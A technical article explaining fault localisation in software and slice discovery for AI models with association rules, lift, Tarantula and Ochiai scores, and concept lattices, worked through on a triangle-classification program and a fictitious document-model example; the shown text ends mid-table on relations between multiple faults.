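# Finding the inputs on which an AI model fails with association rules and concept lattices, compared with fault localisation in software

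## Test results as a table of properties and verdicts

Fault localisation is the search for the part of a program that makes its tests fail, so that a programmer can find the line of code to repair. Slice discovery, a newer counterpart from machine learning, is the search for groups of inputs ("slices") on which a trained model fails unusually often. If a model is right on about 86% of its inputs, for example, an engineer wants to know whether the other 14% have anything in common.

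Two data-mining methods apply to both searches. An association rule is a statement such as "baskets with bread and butter usually contain milk", together with numbers that show how far it holds. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) showed how to extract such rules from a retailer's sales records. Formal concept analysis, a branch of lattice theory, groups the rows of a table by the attributes they share and arranges the groups from general to specific. *Formal Concept analysis enhances Fault Localization in Software* (2008) combined the methods for debugging. It used association rules to find combinations of source lines that go with failure, and formal concept analysis to make the long list of rules readable. *Data Mining-based Techniques* (Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined method in full, with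 definitions that apply to AI models almost unchanged.

### What each search looks for

Software engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, which the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) defines using an IEEE standard. A fault, or bug, is an incorrect step, process or data definition in the program. An error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is an effect that can be observed from outside the program, such as wrong output. A fault can run without causing a failure. In an example from Cellier and colleagues, a condition reads i > 1 where it should read i > 0, but a test with i = 10 still passes. An engineer therefore sees failures in testing and has to reason back to the fault.

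One way to do so with little effort is to compare runs. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) illustrates this with a small program that calculates fees and has five tests, two of which fail. The fifth block of code multiplies by 0.20 where it should multiply by 0.10. Both failing tests execute that block and no passing test does, so it is suspect before anyone has read the code. These techniques count the failing and passing tests that execute each block or line, compute a suspiciousness score from those counts, and rank the blocks or lines by score.

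A trained model has no faulty block of code to find, so the search ends in a description of the inputs on which it fails. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examines a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, a penalty that grows with the model's errors, was 0.35 over 30,000 people, but it was 0.22 for the 10,000 women among them and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These models had learned to rely on the chest drain, a device that doctors use in treatment, and they often erred on patients without one, for whom a missed collapse could be fatal.

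Not every failing input is worth analysing this way. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "error slice" for a subset of inputs on which the failures are systematic. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single failure is weaker evidence in a language model than in ordinary software. In ordinary software, one failing regression test (an old test that engineers rerun after a change) reliably indicates a fault, whereas a new version of a language model can improve overall and still get wrong some cases that the old version got right. The overall score doesn't show which behaviour got worse. A slice gives stronger evidence than a single failure and more detail than the overall score.

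Chung and colleagues add that a slice should be large enough to matter and simple enough for a person to understand at a glance. A model may have a very high error rate on German men aged exactly 30, but there may be too few of them to affect the model's quality. Slices may overlap.

### One table for both

Fault localisation and slice discovery start from the same kind of table. Each row is a test case, which is one input with its expected result for software, or one evaluation example for a model. The last column holds the verdict, PASS or FAIL, and each other column is a property that the test case has or lacks.

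In debugging, the properties are parts of the program, and a cross means that the test executed that part. *Dynamic Code Coverage with Progressive Detail Levels* (2013) records N runs over M components as an N × M matrix of zeros and ones, with the N verdicts in a separate column. Engineers call this record a spectrum. Localisation means finding the columns of the matrix that most resemble the verdicts. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts the matrix to failures in teams of AI agents.

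For a model, the properties are usually metadata values. Very few people share any single value of a numeric feature such as age, so Chung and colleagues split it into ranges, each of which can serve as a yes/no column. Images and free text often lack useful metadata, so someone has to tag them before the search can begin. *GH-ESD* (2025) calls this order of work "tag-then-slice".

Each field has its own words for the parts of the table:

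| Common term | Debugging | Slice discovery | Association rules | Formal concept analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test case | test run | evaluation example | transaction | object |
| property | executed line or block | metadata value, tag | item | attribute |
| whole table | spectrum with verdicts | evaluation results | transaction database | formal context |

Written as (O, A, d), a formal context consists of the objects O, the attributes A and a relation d, which links an object to an attribute wherever the table has a cross.

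### A running example

In this fictitious example, a model answers questions about documents in 1,000 test cases, each with one document. A document may have any of three properties: L (it is long), T (it contains a table) and S (it is a scan). The verdict is FAIL if the model's answer is wrong. The example includes two deliberate causes of failure: L together with T, and S.

| Exact combination | Test cases | Failures | Error rate |
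|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| L | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| T | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| S | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| L, T | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| L, S | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| T, S | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| L, T, S | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| all | 1,000 | 141 | 14.1% |

Neither length alone nor a table alone raises the error rate. Where both causes are present, the error rate is 60%, as expected if the two act independently, because the probability that neither causes an error is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An analyst with real data would have to infer the causes from the counts.

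### Failure rules and their three numbers

A slice is the set of all test cases that share a given set of properties P, whatever other properties they have. The slice L contains 340 documents, made up of the 160 that are only long and the long ones that also have tables, are scans, or both. *AutoSlicer* (2022) likewise defines a slice as the examples that satisfy a conjunction of conditions, and treats the whole dataset as the slice with no conditions. If ext(P) is the slice and |ext(P)| is its size, then |ext(∅)| = 1,000 and |ext({L})| = 340.

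An association rule P → C has a premise P and a conclusion C. Agrawal and colleagues already allowed an analyst to fix the conclusion in advance, for instance to ask for every rule that ends in "Diet Coke". A failure rule is a rule whose conclusion is always FAIL. Three numbers describe it:

- support = |ext(P ∪ {FAIL})|, the number of failing test cases that match the premise
- confidence = |ext(P ∪ {FAIL})| / |ext(P)|, the error rate of the slice
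- lift = confidence / (|ext({FAIL})| / |ext(∅)|), the error rate of the slice divided by the overall error rate

Papers define "support" differently. Agrawal and colleagues divide the count by the total number of transactions, and some papers on slicing use the word for the size of the slice. Cellier and colleagues prefer the plain count for debugging, because it shows directly how many failed tests a rule covers.

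For L → FAIL, the support is 8 + 40 + 12 + 24 = 84. The confidence is 84/340, or 24.7%, and the lift is 0.247/0.141 = 1.75. For {L, T} → FAIL, the support is 40 + 24 = 64 test cases. The confidence is 64/120, or 53.3%, and the lift is 3.78.

Of the 84 failures on long documents, 64 are on documents that also contain tables. Long documents without tables fail in 20 of 220 cases (9.1%), which is below the overall rate, so it would be wrong to conclude from the rule for L alone that the model does badly on long documents in general. This is why premises can contain several properties, as *Formal Concept analysis enhances Fault Localization in Software* proposed for lines of code. Adding a property to a premise can never raise the support, which here falls from 84 to 64, but confidence and lift can rise or fall.

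Confidence alone doesn't show whether a rule's two sides are associated, because it has to be compared with how common the conclusion is overall. Lift makes this comparison by dividing the confidence by that overall frequency, so a lift of 1 means no association. Cellier and colleagues illustrate this with the planets. Four planets are near the Sun, two with moons and two without, so "near → has moons" and "near → has no moons" both have support 2 and confidence 0.5. But six of the eight planets have moons, so the first rule has a lift of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, and the second has a lift of 0.5/0.25 = 2. Nearness to the Sun is therefore associated with having no moons. For failure rules, the confidence is always divided by the same overall error rate, so lift ranks the rules in the same order as confidence and only makes them easier to read.

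### Concepts, closed sets and the lattice

Formal concept analysis defines two operations on the table. For a set of properties P, ext(P) is the set of test cases that have all of them. For a set of test cases X, int(X) is the set of properties that all of them share. A formal concept is a pair (X, P) for which ext(P) = X and int(X) = P. X is called the concept's extent and P its intent.

A set of properties P is closed if int(ext(P)) = P, which means that adding any other property would lose at least one matching test case. The textbook *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) gives an example with a table of four shapes. The shapes with exactly four corners are the rectangle and the square, and both also have a right angle. The set {four corners} is therefore not closed. Its closure is {four corners, right angle}, which forms a formal concept together with {rectangle, square}. This is common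 in programs. If two lines have no branch between them, every normal run that executes one also executes the other, so a set with only one of them is not closed. Using only closed sets avoids listing the same slice under several descriptions.

The formal concepts of a table form its concept lattice. One concept is above another if its extent contains the other's, so large slices with few properties are at the top. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) defines a lattice as an ordered set in which any two elements have a unique lowest element above both and a unique highest element below both. For the slices L and T in the running example, the lowest concept above both is the whole table, and the highest concept below both is {L, T}, with its 120 test cases.

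All eight combinations of L, T and S occur in the example, so every set of these properties is closed and the lattice has eight concepts. They range from the concept covering all 1,000 test cases to the one covering the 40 with all three properties. If every scan in the data were also long, {S} would no longer be closed, because it would pick out the same documents as {L, S}, and the lattice would have only six concepts.

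### What one exception does

Formal concept analysis and association rules treat exceptions differently. In formal concept analysis, an implication P → C is valid only if ext(P) ⊆ ext(C), meaning that every object that has P also has C. In the planet table, "no moons → small" is valid because Mercury and Venus, the two planets without moons, are both small. A single large planet without moons would make the implication invalid (Cellier and colleagues write that an exception "kills the rule"), but it would only lower the confidence of the corresponding association rule.

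In the running example, 56 of the 120 long documents with tables pass, so {L, T} → FAIL is not a valid implication. Even with S added to the premise, 16 of 40 pass. No combination of the three properties implies FAIL, so a search for exact implications would find nothing, even though one cause multiplies the error rate by ten. On the same data, the association rule {L, T} → FAIL has a confidence of 53.3% and a lift of 3.78.

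For rules that tolerate exceptions, someone has to decide how much support and lift is enough, and Cellier and colleagues concede that no absolute threshold separates good confidence values from bad ones. Exact concepts need no threshold, and they record rare regularities as well as common ones. But debugging also requires some tolerance of exceptions, because a test can execute a faulty line and still pass. Cellier and colleagues therefore select failure rules by support and lift, then apply formal concept analysis to the premises of the rules they have kept.

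### Where the columns come from

The two tables look alike, but their columns come from different sources, which affects how the results can be used. In software, the columns come from the program itself, and instrumentation (extra code that logs each line as it runs) fills in the cells. A programmer whose search ends at line 84 can edit that line and run the tests again. For a model, people choose which properties of the inputs to record, and they can miss important ones. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that slicing by metadata works only if the right categories are present in the data. If the document model also failed on handwriting, nobody would see that pattern in the table, because it has no column for handwriting. An engineer also can't fix "long" or "contains a table" as a programmer fixes a line, because these are properties of the documents and the defect is in the model or its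 training data. After finding the slice {L, T}, the engineer still has to decide what to change.

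## Failure rules and ranked lines in software

The simplest failure rule for a program has one line in its premise, as in "line 84 → FAIL". Spectrum-based fault localisation evaluates one such rule for each line and sorts the lines by score. The score of a line e depends on four counts, taken from a test suite with F failing and P passing tests:

| | Failing tests | Passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| execute line e | f | p |
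| do not execute line e | F − f | P − p |

The support of the rule e → FAIL is f, and its confidence is f/(f + p).

### Tarantula, Ochiai and lift

Jones, Harrold and Stasko (2002), in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, coloured source code to show programmers how each line took part in passing and failing tests. Lines that went with failure were red and the others green. The score behind the colours, Tarantula, compares the share of failing tests that execute a line with the share of passing tests that do:

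- Tarantula(e) = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

It is 1 if only failing tests execute the line and 0.5 if the two shares are equal. Ochiai, a score that came from molecular biology, is also in wide use:

- Ochiai(e) = f / √(F × (f + p))

Denmat, Ducassé and Ridoux (2005), in *Data Mining and Cross-checking of Execution Traces*, restated Tarantula in terms of association rules, and Cellier and colleagues identify the matching measure as lift. The two numbers differ, but they put lines in the same order. If r = f/p is the ratio of failing to passing tests that execute the line, then:

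- Tarantula(e) = 1 / (1 + (F/P)/r)
- lift(e → FAIL) = ((F + P)/F) × 1 / (1 + 1/r)

For a given test suite, F and P are the same for every line, so both scores depend only on r and rise with it. Maamar, Lazaar and colleagues (2017) note in *Fault localization using itemset mining under constraints* that a third measure, the growth rate (f/F)/(p/P), ranks the lines in the same order.

Ochiai can give a different order. Its square is (f/F) × f/(f + p), the share of all failures that the rule covers multiplied by the rule's confidence, so a line scores higher if it accounts for more of the failures. The running example shows the difference if L, T and S take the place of lines:

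| Premise | f | p | Lift | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 81 | 199 | 2.05 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| S | 68 | 192 | 1.85 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| L | 84 | 256 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Ochiai moves L above S because L covers 84 failures and S only 68. This makes the ranking worse here, since scans cause failures by themselves and length doesn't. In other cases, the weight Ochiai gives to support helps. Aribi, Maamar and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Fault Localization Using Constraint Programming and Pattern Mining*, point out that Tarantula gives two lines the same maximum score if no passing test executes either, even when one failing test executes the first line and 1,000 execute the second. With 1,000 failing tests in total, Ochiai gives the lines scores of 0.03 and 1.

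### What one-line rules take for granted

All three scores put T first in the running example, although a table alone does no harm. T scores highly because it often occurs together with L or S. Denmat and colleagues traced problems of this kind to three hypotheses behind one-line rules:

- **Single faulty statement.** There is a statement that one can call faulty. Cellier and colleagues put this more strongly: each failure originates in a single faulty statement.
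- **Independence.** The score of one line does not depend on the scores of others.
- **Frequent failure.** Executing the faulty statement leads to a failure most of the time.

Denmat and colleagues judged all three hard to satisfy. In the running example, L and T cause failures only in combination, so no single property is at fault. Independence fails in almost any program, because lines that always run together have identical counts. If one of them is faulty, the others look equally suspicious. A fault may also be a missing statement, such as a forgotten initialisation. It has no line of its own, so the rules can only point to the lines that later read the variable, and the programmer has to work out what is missing.

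Rules with several lines in the premise relax the first two hypotheses. They can represent a combination of lines as the cause, and lines that run together can appear in one rule instead of in separate ones. The frequent-failure hypothesis remains, and Cellier and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like most others, relies on it. If every test executes the faulty line, as happens with code at the start of a program, the lift of that line is 1 however many tests fail. Tests that execute a fault but pass by luck cause a milder form of the same problem.

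### A triangle program with one wrong condition

Cellier and colleagues demonstrate failure rules on Trityp, a short program that researchers have long used as a benchmark for generating tests. It takes three lengths, i, j and k, and reports whether they form a scalene, isosceles or equilateral triangle, or no triangle. The demonstration uses mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain a small deliberate fault.

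The program first records which sides are equal: code 1 if i = j (line 64), code 2 if i = k (line 66) and code 3 if j = k (line 68). It then checks that the sides can form a triangle. Line 84 should handle code 2 by testing whether i + k > j, but in mutant 1 it tests for code 3 instead. Isosceles triangles with i = k therefore match no branch and reach line 90, which classifies them as "not a triangle". Lengths with j = k now go through line 84, where i + k > j is always true for them, so the program accepts them as isosceles even if i is too long to form a triangle with the other two sides.

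Working through seven inputs by hand gives the following table, which leaves out lines that do not help to tell the runs apart:

| i, j, k | Correct answer | Mutant's answer | Executed lines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | isosceles | not a triangle | 66, 81, 84, 87, 90 | FAIL |
| 5, 2, 2 | not a triangle | isosceles | 68, 81, 84, 85 | FAIL |
| 3, 2, 2 | isosceles | isosceles | 68, 81, 84, 85 | PASS |
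| 2, 5, 2 | not a triangle | not a triangle | 66, 81, 84, 87, 90 | PASS |
| 2, 2, 5 | not a triangle | not a triangle | 64, 81, 84, 87, 90 | PASS |
| 2, 2, 3 | isosceles | isosceles | 64, 81, 82 | PASS |
| 3, 4, 5 | scalene | scalene | 74 | PASS |

For each failing run, a passing run executes exactly the same lines, so no set of lines implies failure without exception. Two failing and three passing runs execute line 84, which gives it a confidence of 2/5 and a lift of 1.4. One failing and one passing run execute each of lines 66, 68 and 85, which gives them a lift of 1.75. Ranking by lift (or Tarantula) puts these three correct lines ahead of the faulty line 84, because each is executed in one kind of failure and in few passing runs. Cellier and colleagues report the same effect on their full test suite, where the order by lift is 85, 66, 68, 84. On the seven inputs, Ochiai would put line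 84 first, with 0.63 against 0.50 for the other three, because its score also increases with the number of failing runs that execute a line.

When a premise can contain several lines, the rules describe paths through the program. The rule {66, 81, 84, 87, 90} → FAIL describes the path of the misclassified triangles with i = k, and {68, 81, 84, 85} → FAIL describes the path of the other kind of failure. Both premises contain lines 81 and 84. A programmer learns more from these rules than from a ranked list in which lines 85 and 66 are next to each other for unrelated reasons.

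### Why the rules become too many

A failing test gives a support of at least 1 to every set of lines that it executes. If it executes 20 lines, it produces 2²⁰ − 1 premises, or more than a million. Many of these premises describe the same test runs, and using closed sets removes that repetition. For mutant 1, Cellier and colleagues also require a lift of at least 1.25, which leaves nine rules. Larger programs leave many more, so Cellier and colleagues arrange the rules in a lattice.

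A minimum support threshold saves more work than a lift threshold because support never rises when a premise grows. Once a search finds a premise below the minimum support, it can skip every larger premise that contains it. However, a rule with high support can still be useless. If every test runs the same opening lines, those lines have the highest possible support but don't distinguish failing tests from passing ones.

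Lift allows no such shortcut, because adding a line to a premise can raise or lower it. On the seven triangle inputs, adding line 66 to the premise {84} raises the lift from 1.4 to 1.75, whereas adding line 90 lowers it to 1.17. If the minimum lift for the document model were 2, L (1.75) and S (1.85) would both fall short, but {L, S} would pass with 2.55. A search that discarded premises with too low a lift would never reach {L, S}. Cellier and colleagues conclude that the rules have to be listed first and filtered by lift afterwards, so the minimum support has to keep the list manageable. In their experiments, a suitable minimum was a few per cent of all test cases. A fault that causes fewer failures than the minimum does not appear in the results, and for a very rare fault the minimum may have to be lowered to 1.

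Support and lift also change as the test suite grows. One new test case changes the rule {L, T} → FAIL in the running example as follows:

| New test case | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64 | 53.3% | 3.783 |
| long with a table, fails | 65 | 53.7% | 3.787 |
| long with a table, passes | 64 | 52.9% | 3.755 |
| any other document, fails | 64 | 53.3% | 3.760 |
| any other document, passes | 64 | 53.3% | 3.786 |

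Passing tests outside the slice thus raise a rule's lift without adding evidence about the slice. Cellier and colleagues give these directions as general laws, but there is an exception when a rule already covers every failure. Its lift is then the number of all tests divided by the number that match the premise, so one more matching failure lowers it. For example, a third failing test through line 84 would reduce that line's lift from 1.4 to 1.33 while raising its confidence from 40% to 50%.

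### Sequences of blocks

A spectrum records which lines ran but not in what order, and some faults only show after a particular sequence of steps. Cellier and colleagues describe a variant that mines N-grams, which are runs of N consecutive items. It has five steps:

1. Record the exact order of execution in each test, and merge lines that always follow one another into blocks.
2. List all N-grams of blocks up to a length of two or three. A sequence of N blocks captures N − 1 branches, so short ones usually suffice.
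3. Find the blocks that occur in every failing trace, and discard any N-gram that contains none of them.
4. Discard N-grams below a minimum support, for which the chapter recommends 90% of the failing traces.
5. Sort the rest by confidence, and list the program's lines in the order in which they first appear.

On the seven triangle inputs, these filters would remove lines 66, 68 and 85, which occur in only one of the two failing traces, and keep line 84. This relies on all failures having something in common. If two unrelated faults each caused half of the failures, neither faulty block would be in every failing trace, and the method could discard both. A version for graphical interfaces, which mines sequences of user actions, keeps any action that occurs in at least one failing test.

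### Searching for the best sets of lines

Maamar and colleagues avoid having to choose a minimum lift by searching for the k most suspicious sets of lines. They use constraint programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver finds one. Each set must be closed and occur in at least one failing test. A set ranks higher if more failing tests execute it, and ties go to the set that fewer passing tests execute. Once the solver has k sets, it replaces the lowest-ranked one whenever it finds a set that ranks higher, and it stops when no such set exists.

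The next step uses the sets to rank lines, starting from the best set and going down the list. Lines in the best set that are missing from some later set come first, followed by lines that occur in every set, and then lines that occur only in later sets.

Maamar and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-line program that counts characters, in which line 3 adds 2 where it should add 1. Six of its eight tests fail. Lines 3, 5 and 7 all get a Tarantula score of 1 because no passing test executes them, although six failing tests execute line 3, while only three execute line 5 and two execute line 7. The best set of lines is {1, 2, 3, 10}, which six failing tests and no passing tests execute. The next is {1, 2, 10}, which the same six failing tests and one passing test execute. Line 3 is the only line in the first set that is missing from the second, so it alone ranks first.

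### Measured results

Maamar and colleagues tested their tool, F-CPminer, on the Siemens suite, a standard set of seven small C programs with 65 to 245 executable lines each. They used 111 faulty versions, each with one fault, and measured the exam score, the percentage of statements that a programmer would check before reaching the fault. Since several lines can share a rank, they calculated the score twice, first with the faulty line last among the tied lines (pessimistic) and then with it first (optimistic).

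On the pessimistic count, F-CPminer did better than Tarantula on 61 versions, worse on 29 and the same on 21. Over all versions, a programmer would have to check 2,861 statements with F-CPminer, about 18% fewer than the 3,482 with Tarantula. F-CPminer's average score was better on the program PrintTokens2 (2.7% against 16.4%) but worse on Schedule (25.3% against 6.7%). A statistical test favoured F-CPminer with only 80% confidence on the pessimistic count and 98% on the optimistic one. Tarantula took milliseconds, whereas F-CPminer took about two and a half minutes on average for the largest program.

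Aribi and colleagues added Ochiai to the comparison, along with a successor to F-CPminer called MultiLoc. MultiLoc makes sure that every line occurs in at least one set, and its ranking step does not assume a single fault. They also built 15 versions with two to four faults each. The average pessimistic exam scores, for which lower is better, were:

| Method | One fault (111 versions) | Two to four faults (15 versions) |
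|---|---|---|
| MultiLoc | 18.8% | 37.8% |
| F-CPminer | 20.4% | 51.9% |
| Ochiai | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| Tarantula | 25.5% | 48.9% |

With one fault, replacing Tarantula with Ochiai brings most of the improvement that F-CPminer offers and takes almost no extra computation. The case for mining sets of lines is therefore weaker than it appears when F-CPminer is compared only with Tarantula. With several faults, F-CPminer performs worse than both formulas because it assumes a single faulty statement. In the versions with four faults, it never found the fourth. MultiLoc clearly performs best with several faults, but 15 versions of small programs with randomly combined faults are weak evidence for software in general.

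### Fault localisation in 2025 and 2026

Ranking lines by coverage is still common. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes this method, spectrum-based localisation, as a widespread component of automatic program repair systems, and names Tarantula, Ochiai and a related score, DStar, as the representative formulas.

The weakness of spectrum formulas is clearest for faults that change a value without changing the execution path. In *SemLoc*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a function that adds a number where it should subtract it. All four of its tests execute the same lines in the same order, yet two pass and two fail, so every executed line gets the same score. They collected 809 real bugs from 750 GitHub projects and tried six spectrum formulas. Even the best formula failed to put the faulty line first in 83.8% of the programs.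 In 185 programs, the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines the tests executed. The collection is a hard test for these formulas because it draws on a database of small fixes, such as corrections to operators and constants, and because the task is to find a line within one function. The results still show that the ranking depends heavily on what the columns of the table record.

A language model did far better on the same bugs. It put the faulty line first in 50.0% of the programs when given only the function, and in 82.0% when also given the tests, their error messages and the other inputs that SemLoc uses. SemLoc reached 81.4%, which is not significantly different from the 82.0%. SemLoc's advantage is that programmers can check its answers. It has the language model write conditions that should hold at particular points in the code, such as "no shifted value is positive", and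 records which tests violate each one. These violations replace executed lines as the columns of the spectrum, and the Ochiai formula scores them as before. In the 185 programs with large ties, violations alone put the faulty line first in 40.9%, compared with 2.2% for Ochiai on executed lines. SemLoc then patches the suspected line and reruns the tests. For 68.4% of its top answers it found a patch that made all tests pass, and 93.6% of those answers were correct.

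Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, object to ranking by association because a programmer wants to know what caused a failure, and a correlated line may have had no part in it. Mutation-based localisation instead changes the code in many small ways and observes which tests change their outcome. It often uses the old formulas with new counts, so that in Tarantula, f becomes the number of failing tests that pass after a change. Navaratnarajah and colleagues build on this by estimating each code element's responsibility for a failure. If the outcome changes only when k other elements change too, the responsibility is at most 1/(1 + k), and changes that break passing tests count for less. On Defects4J, a benchmark of real Java bugs, their tool put the faulty element first 16% more often than the best mutation-based methods using the same changes.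 The experiment compares methods that change the program, so it doesn't measure the gain over plain coverage, which needs only one run of each test.

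## The failure lattice and programs with several faults

A list of failure rules doesn't show which rules concern the same failures, or which failures remain unexplained once a programmer has found the first fault. Cellier and colleagues address both problems by putting the rules into a second table. Its rows are failure rules, where the first table's rows were test cases. Its columns are program lines, and a cross means that the rule's premise contains that line. Formal concept analysis then arranges the rules in a concept lattice called the failure lattice.

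### From rules to a lattice

The seven triangle inputs from the previous section are enough to build a failure lattice by hand. Five closed premises have a lift above 1:

| Rule | Lines in the premise | Failing tests | Passing tests | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81 | 2 | 4 | 1.17 |
| R2 | 81, 84 | 2 | 3 | 1.40 |
| R3 | 81, 84, 87, 90 | 1 | 2 | 1.17 |
| R4 | 66, 81, 84, 87, 90 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
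| R5 | 68, 81, 84, 85 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |

No two rules have the same premise, so each rule has a concept of its own. A concept is below another if its premise contains all of the other's lines and more:

```
R1: 81
└── R2: + 84
    ├── R3: + 87, 90
    │   └── R4: + 66
    └── R5: + 68, 85
```

Each concept in the drawing is labelled with only the lines that it adds to those above it. To get the full premise of R4, one collects the labels on the way up: 66, then 87 and 90, then 84, then 81. The complete lattice also has a bottom concept, which contains every line but corresponds to no rule.

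Moving up the lattice therefore never lowers support, but it can raise or lower lift. From R4 up to R1, lift goes from 1.75 to 1.17, then to 1.40 and back to 1.17.

### Support clusters

R4's premise contains R3's, so every failing test that matches R4 also matches R3. Both rules have a support of 1, so they match the same failing test. Cellier and colleagues call a group of comparable concepts with equal support a support cluster. R3 and R4 form one cluster, R1 and R2 form another, and R5 is alone in a third.

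Two rules with equal support can cover different failures if neither premise contains the other. For example, R4 and R5 each cover one failing test, but not the same one. In the running example of the document model, {L, S} and {T, S} each match 36 failing documents, but only 24 failing documents match both.

Within a cluster, the rules differ only in how many passing tests they match, and the fewer they match, the higher their lift. A longer premise can't match more passing tests than a shorter one it contains, so the longest premise has the highest lift.

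The concept with this longest premise is the head of the cluster. Its premise consists of all the lines that the cluster's failing tests share, so there is only one head, and its premise includes every line in the cluster's other rules. A programmer who reads the head's premise can skip the rest of the cluster. In their chapter, Cellier and colleagues describe the head as having the "largest extent", which must be a slip, because by their own theorem on lift the head is the most specific concept.

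A higher lift doesn't mean a better explanation when rules come from different clusters, because they cover different failures. R4 and R5 have a lift of 1.75 and each cover one of the two failures. R2 covers both and contains the faulty line 84, but its lift is 1.40 because three passing tests also match it.

The full test suite for mutant 1 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Of the nine rules in its lattice, only the heads of three clusters need reading, with supports of 60, 52 and 112. The head with support 112 has the faulty line 84 in its label. These supports fit the two effects of the fault, which makes the program reject valid triangles with i = k and accept impossible ones with j = k. No input belongs to both groups, every failing input executes line 84, and 60 + 52 = 112. Sorting the suspect lines by lift put line 84 behind three correct lines, but in the lattice the two groups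 of failures meet at line 84.

The support and lift thresholds determine how much of this structure is visible. Raising the minimum lift removes first the upper members of each cluster, then whole clusters. On the seven inputs, a minimum lift of 1.25 leaves only the three heads, R2, R4 and R5. Cellier and colleagues compare the minimum support to the resolution of an image. They suggest starting with a high value, which reveals the most common faults with little effort, and then lowering it step by step. Each step produces a new lattice. An outer loop adds test cases as the program gains functions or users report new failures.

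### Searching from the bottom up

The search begins at the failure concepts, the most specific concepts whose lines all occur together in some failing run. For the seven inputs, these are R4 and R5. In a large test suite, one failure concept usually represents a group of failing tests, so there are far fewer failure concepts than failures. Failure concepts describe the failing runs only approximately, because the thresholds have already removed some lines.

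Cellier, Ducassé, Ferré and Ridoux presented the search in *Multiple Fault Localization with Data Mining* (2011). It handles any number of faults after a single run of the test suite, and it needs no estimate of how many there are. It keeps one list of concepts to explore and another of failure concepts to explain:

1. Put every failure concept on both lists.
2. Take a concept off the first list and show its label to the programmer, together with all lines shown earlier.
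3. If the programmer finds no fault, add the concepts directly above it to the first list.
4. If the programmer finds a fault, mark the concept, the rest of its support cluster and everything below it as explained, and remove them from both lists.
5. Repeat from step 2 until either list is empty.

If the second list becomes empty, the faults found so far account for every failure concept, and the programmer can stop even if the first list still contains concepts. The lines shown so far make up the fault context, and Cellier and colleagues measure the programmer's effort by its size.

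### Three faults in one program

Cellier and colleagues demonstrate the search on a version of the triangle program that combines mutants 1, 2 and 6. Mutant 1 has the wrong condition in line 84. Mutant 2 stores code 0 in line 79 instead of recording an equilateral triangle, and mutant 6 does the same in line 74 for scalene triangles, so the program reports both kinds as "not a triangle".

Of 400 test runs, 168 fail. With a minimum support of 4 and a minimum lift of 1, the lattice has four failure concepts, numbered 5, 13, 12 and 9. The programmer takes concepts in the order in which they joined the list:

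| Step | Concept | New lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 74 | fault in line 74 |
| 2 | 13 | 64, 79 | fault in line 79 |
| 3 | 12 | 87, 90 | no fault, so concepts 7 and 11 join the list |
| 4 | 9 | 85, 101 | no fault, so concept 8 joins the list |
| 5 | 7 | 81, 84 | fault in line 84, which also explains concepts 12 and 9 |

Line 64 appears in step 2 although it is correct. It runs when i = j, which among the failing runs happens only with equilateral triangles.

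Steps 3 to 5 show why the programmer keeps the earlier lines in view. The faulty line 84 looks normal on its own, but a programmer who has just read line 87 can notice that two successive branches test for the same code and that no branch handles code 2.

After step 5, every failure concept has been explained, so the programmer does not need to read concepts 11 and 8. The chapter gives the number of faults as four at this point, but the program combines three mutants and the walk-through names only three faults. There are four failure concepts because the fault in line 84 produces two kinds of failure, so the number of failure concepts is not a reliable count of the faults.

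The programmer has read nine of the program's roughly 30 executable lines, nearly a third, to find three faults. The count also depends on the order of the search, which the algorithm leaves open. If the programmer had gone directly from concept 12 up to concept 7 and recognised the fault there, they would not have needed to read concept 9. They would then have skipped lines 85 and 101 and read only seven lines.

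### The competent debugger

The stopping rule depends on what Cellier and colleagues call the competent debugger hypothesis, which assumes that the person debugging recognises a fault whenever the displayed lines contain a hint of it. Recognising a fault can require more than checking each line, for example when the fault is a missing statement. With a competent debugger and a minimum support of 1, the search always ends with every failure concept explained.

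A programmer who overlooks a fault moves on to more general concepts. The lines in these concepts occur in more and more runs, including passing ones, so the programmer has more to read and less of it is specific to the failure. If the programmer never recognises the fault, the search ends when no concepts are left to explore. Some failure concepts then remain unexplained, so the programmer at least knows that something is missing. Failure concepts can also remain unexplained if the minimum support is too high.

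Blaming a correct line does more damage, because the search then marks everything below that concept as explained and may never reach the real fault. The algorithm has no step to catch this mistake, such as repairing the suspected line and rerunning the tests. An empty list of unexplained failures therefore shows only that the programmer is satisfied with the explanations, which may still be wrong.

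### Four relations between two faults

With several faults in a program, what the programmer sees in the lattice depends on which tests each fault makes fail. Cellier and colleagues compare the sets of failing tests that detect each of two faults:

| Sets of failing tests | Name | Position in the lattice | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | mutually strongly dependent | both in one support cluster | failing tests can't separate the faults |
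| one inside the other | strongly dependent | the fault with fewer failures is below the other, in a different cluster | the lower fault comes first, and the search has to go on |
| partly overlapping | loosely dependent | in two clusters that may share concepts below them | the search has to leave the shared concepts again in the direction of the second fault |
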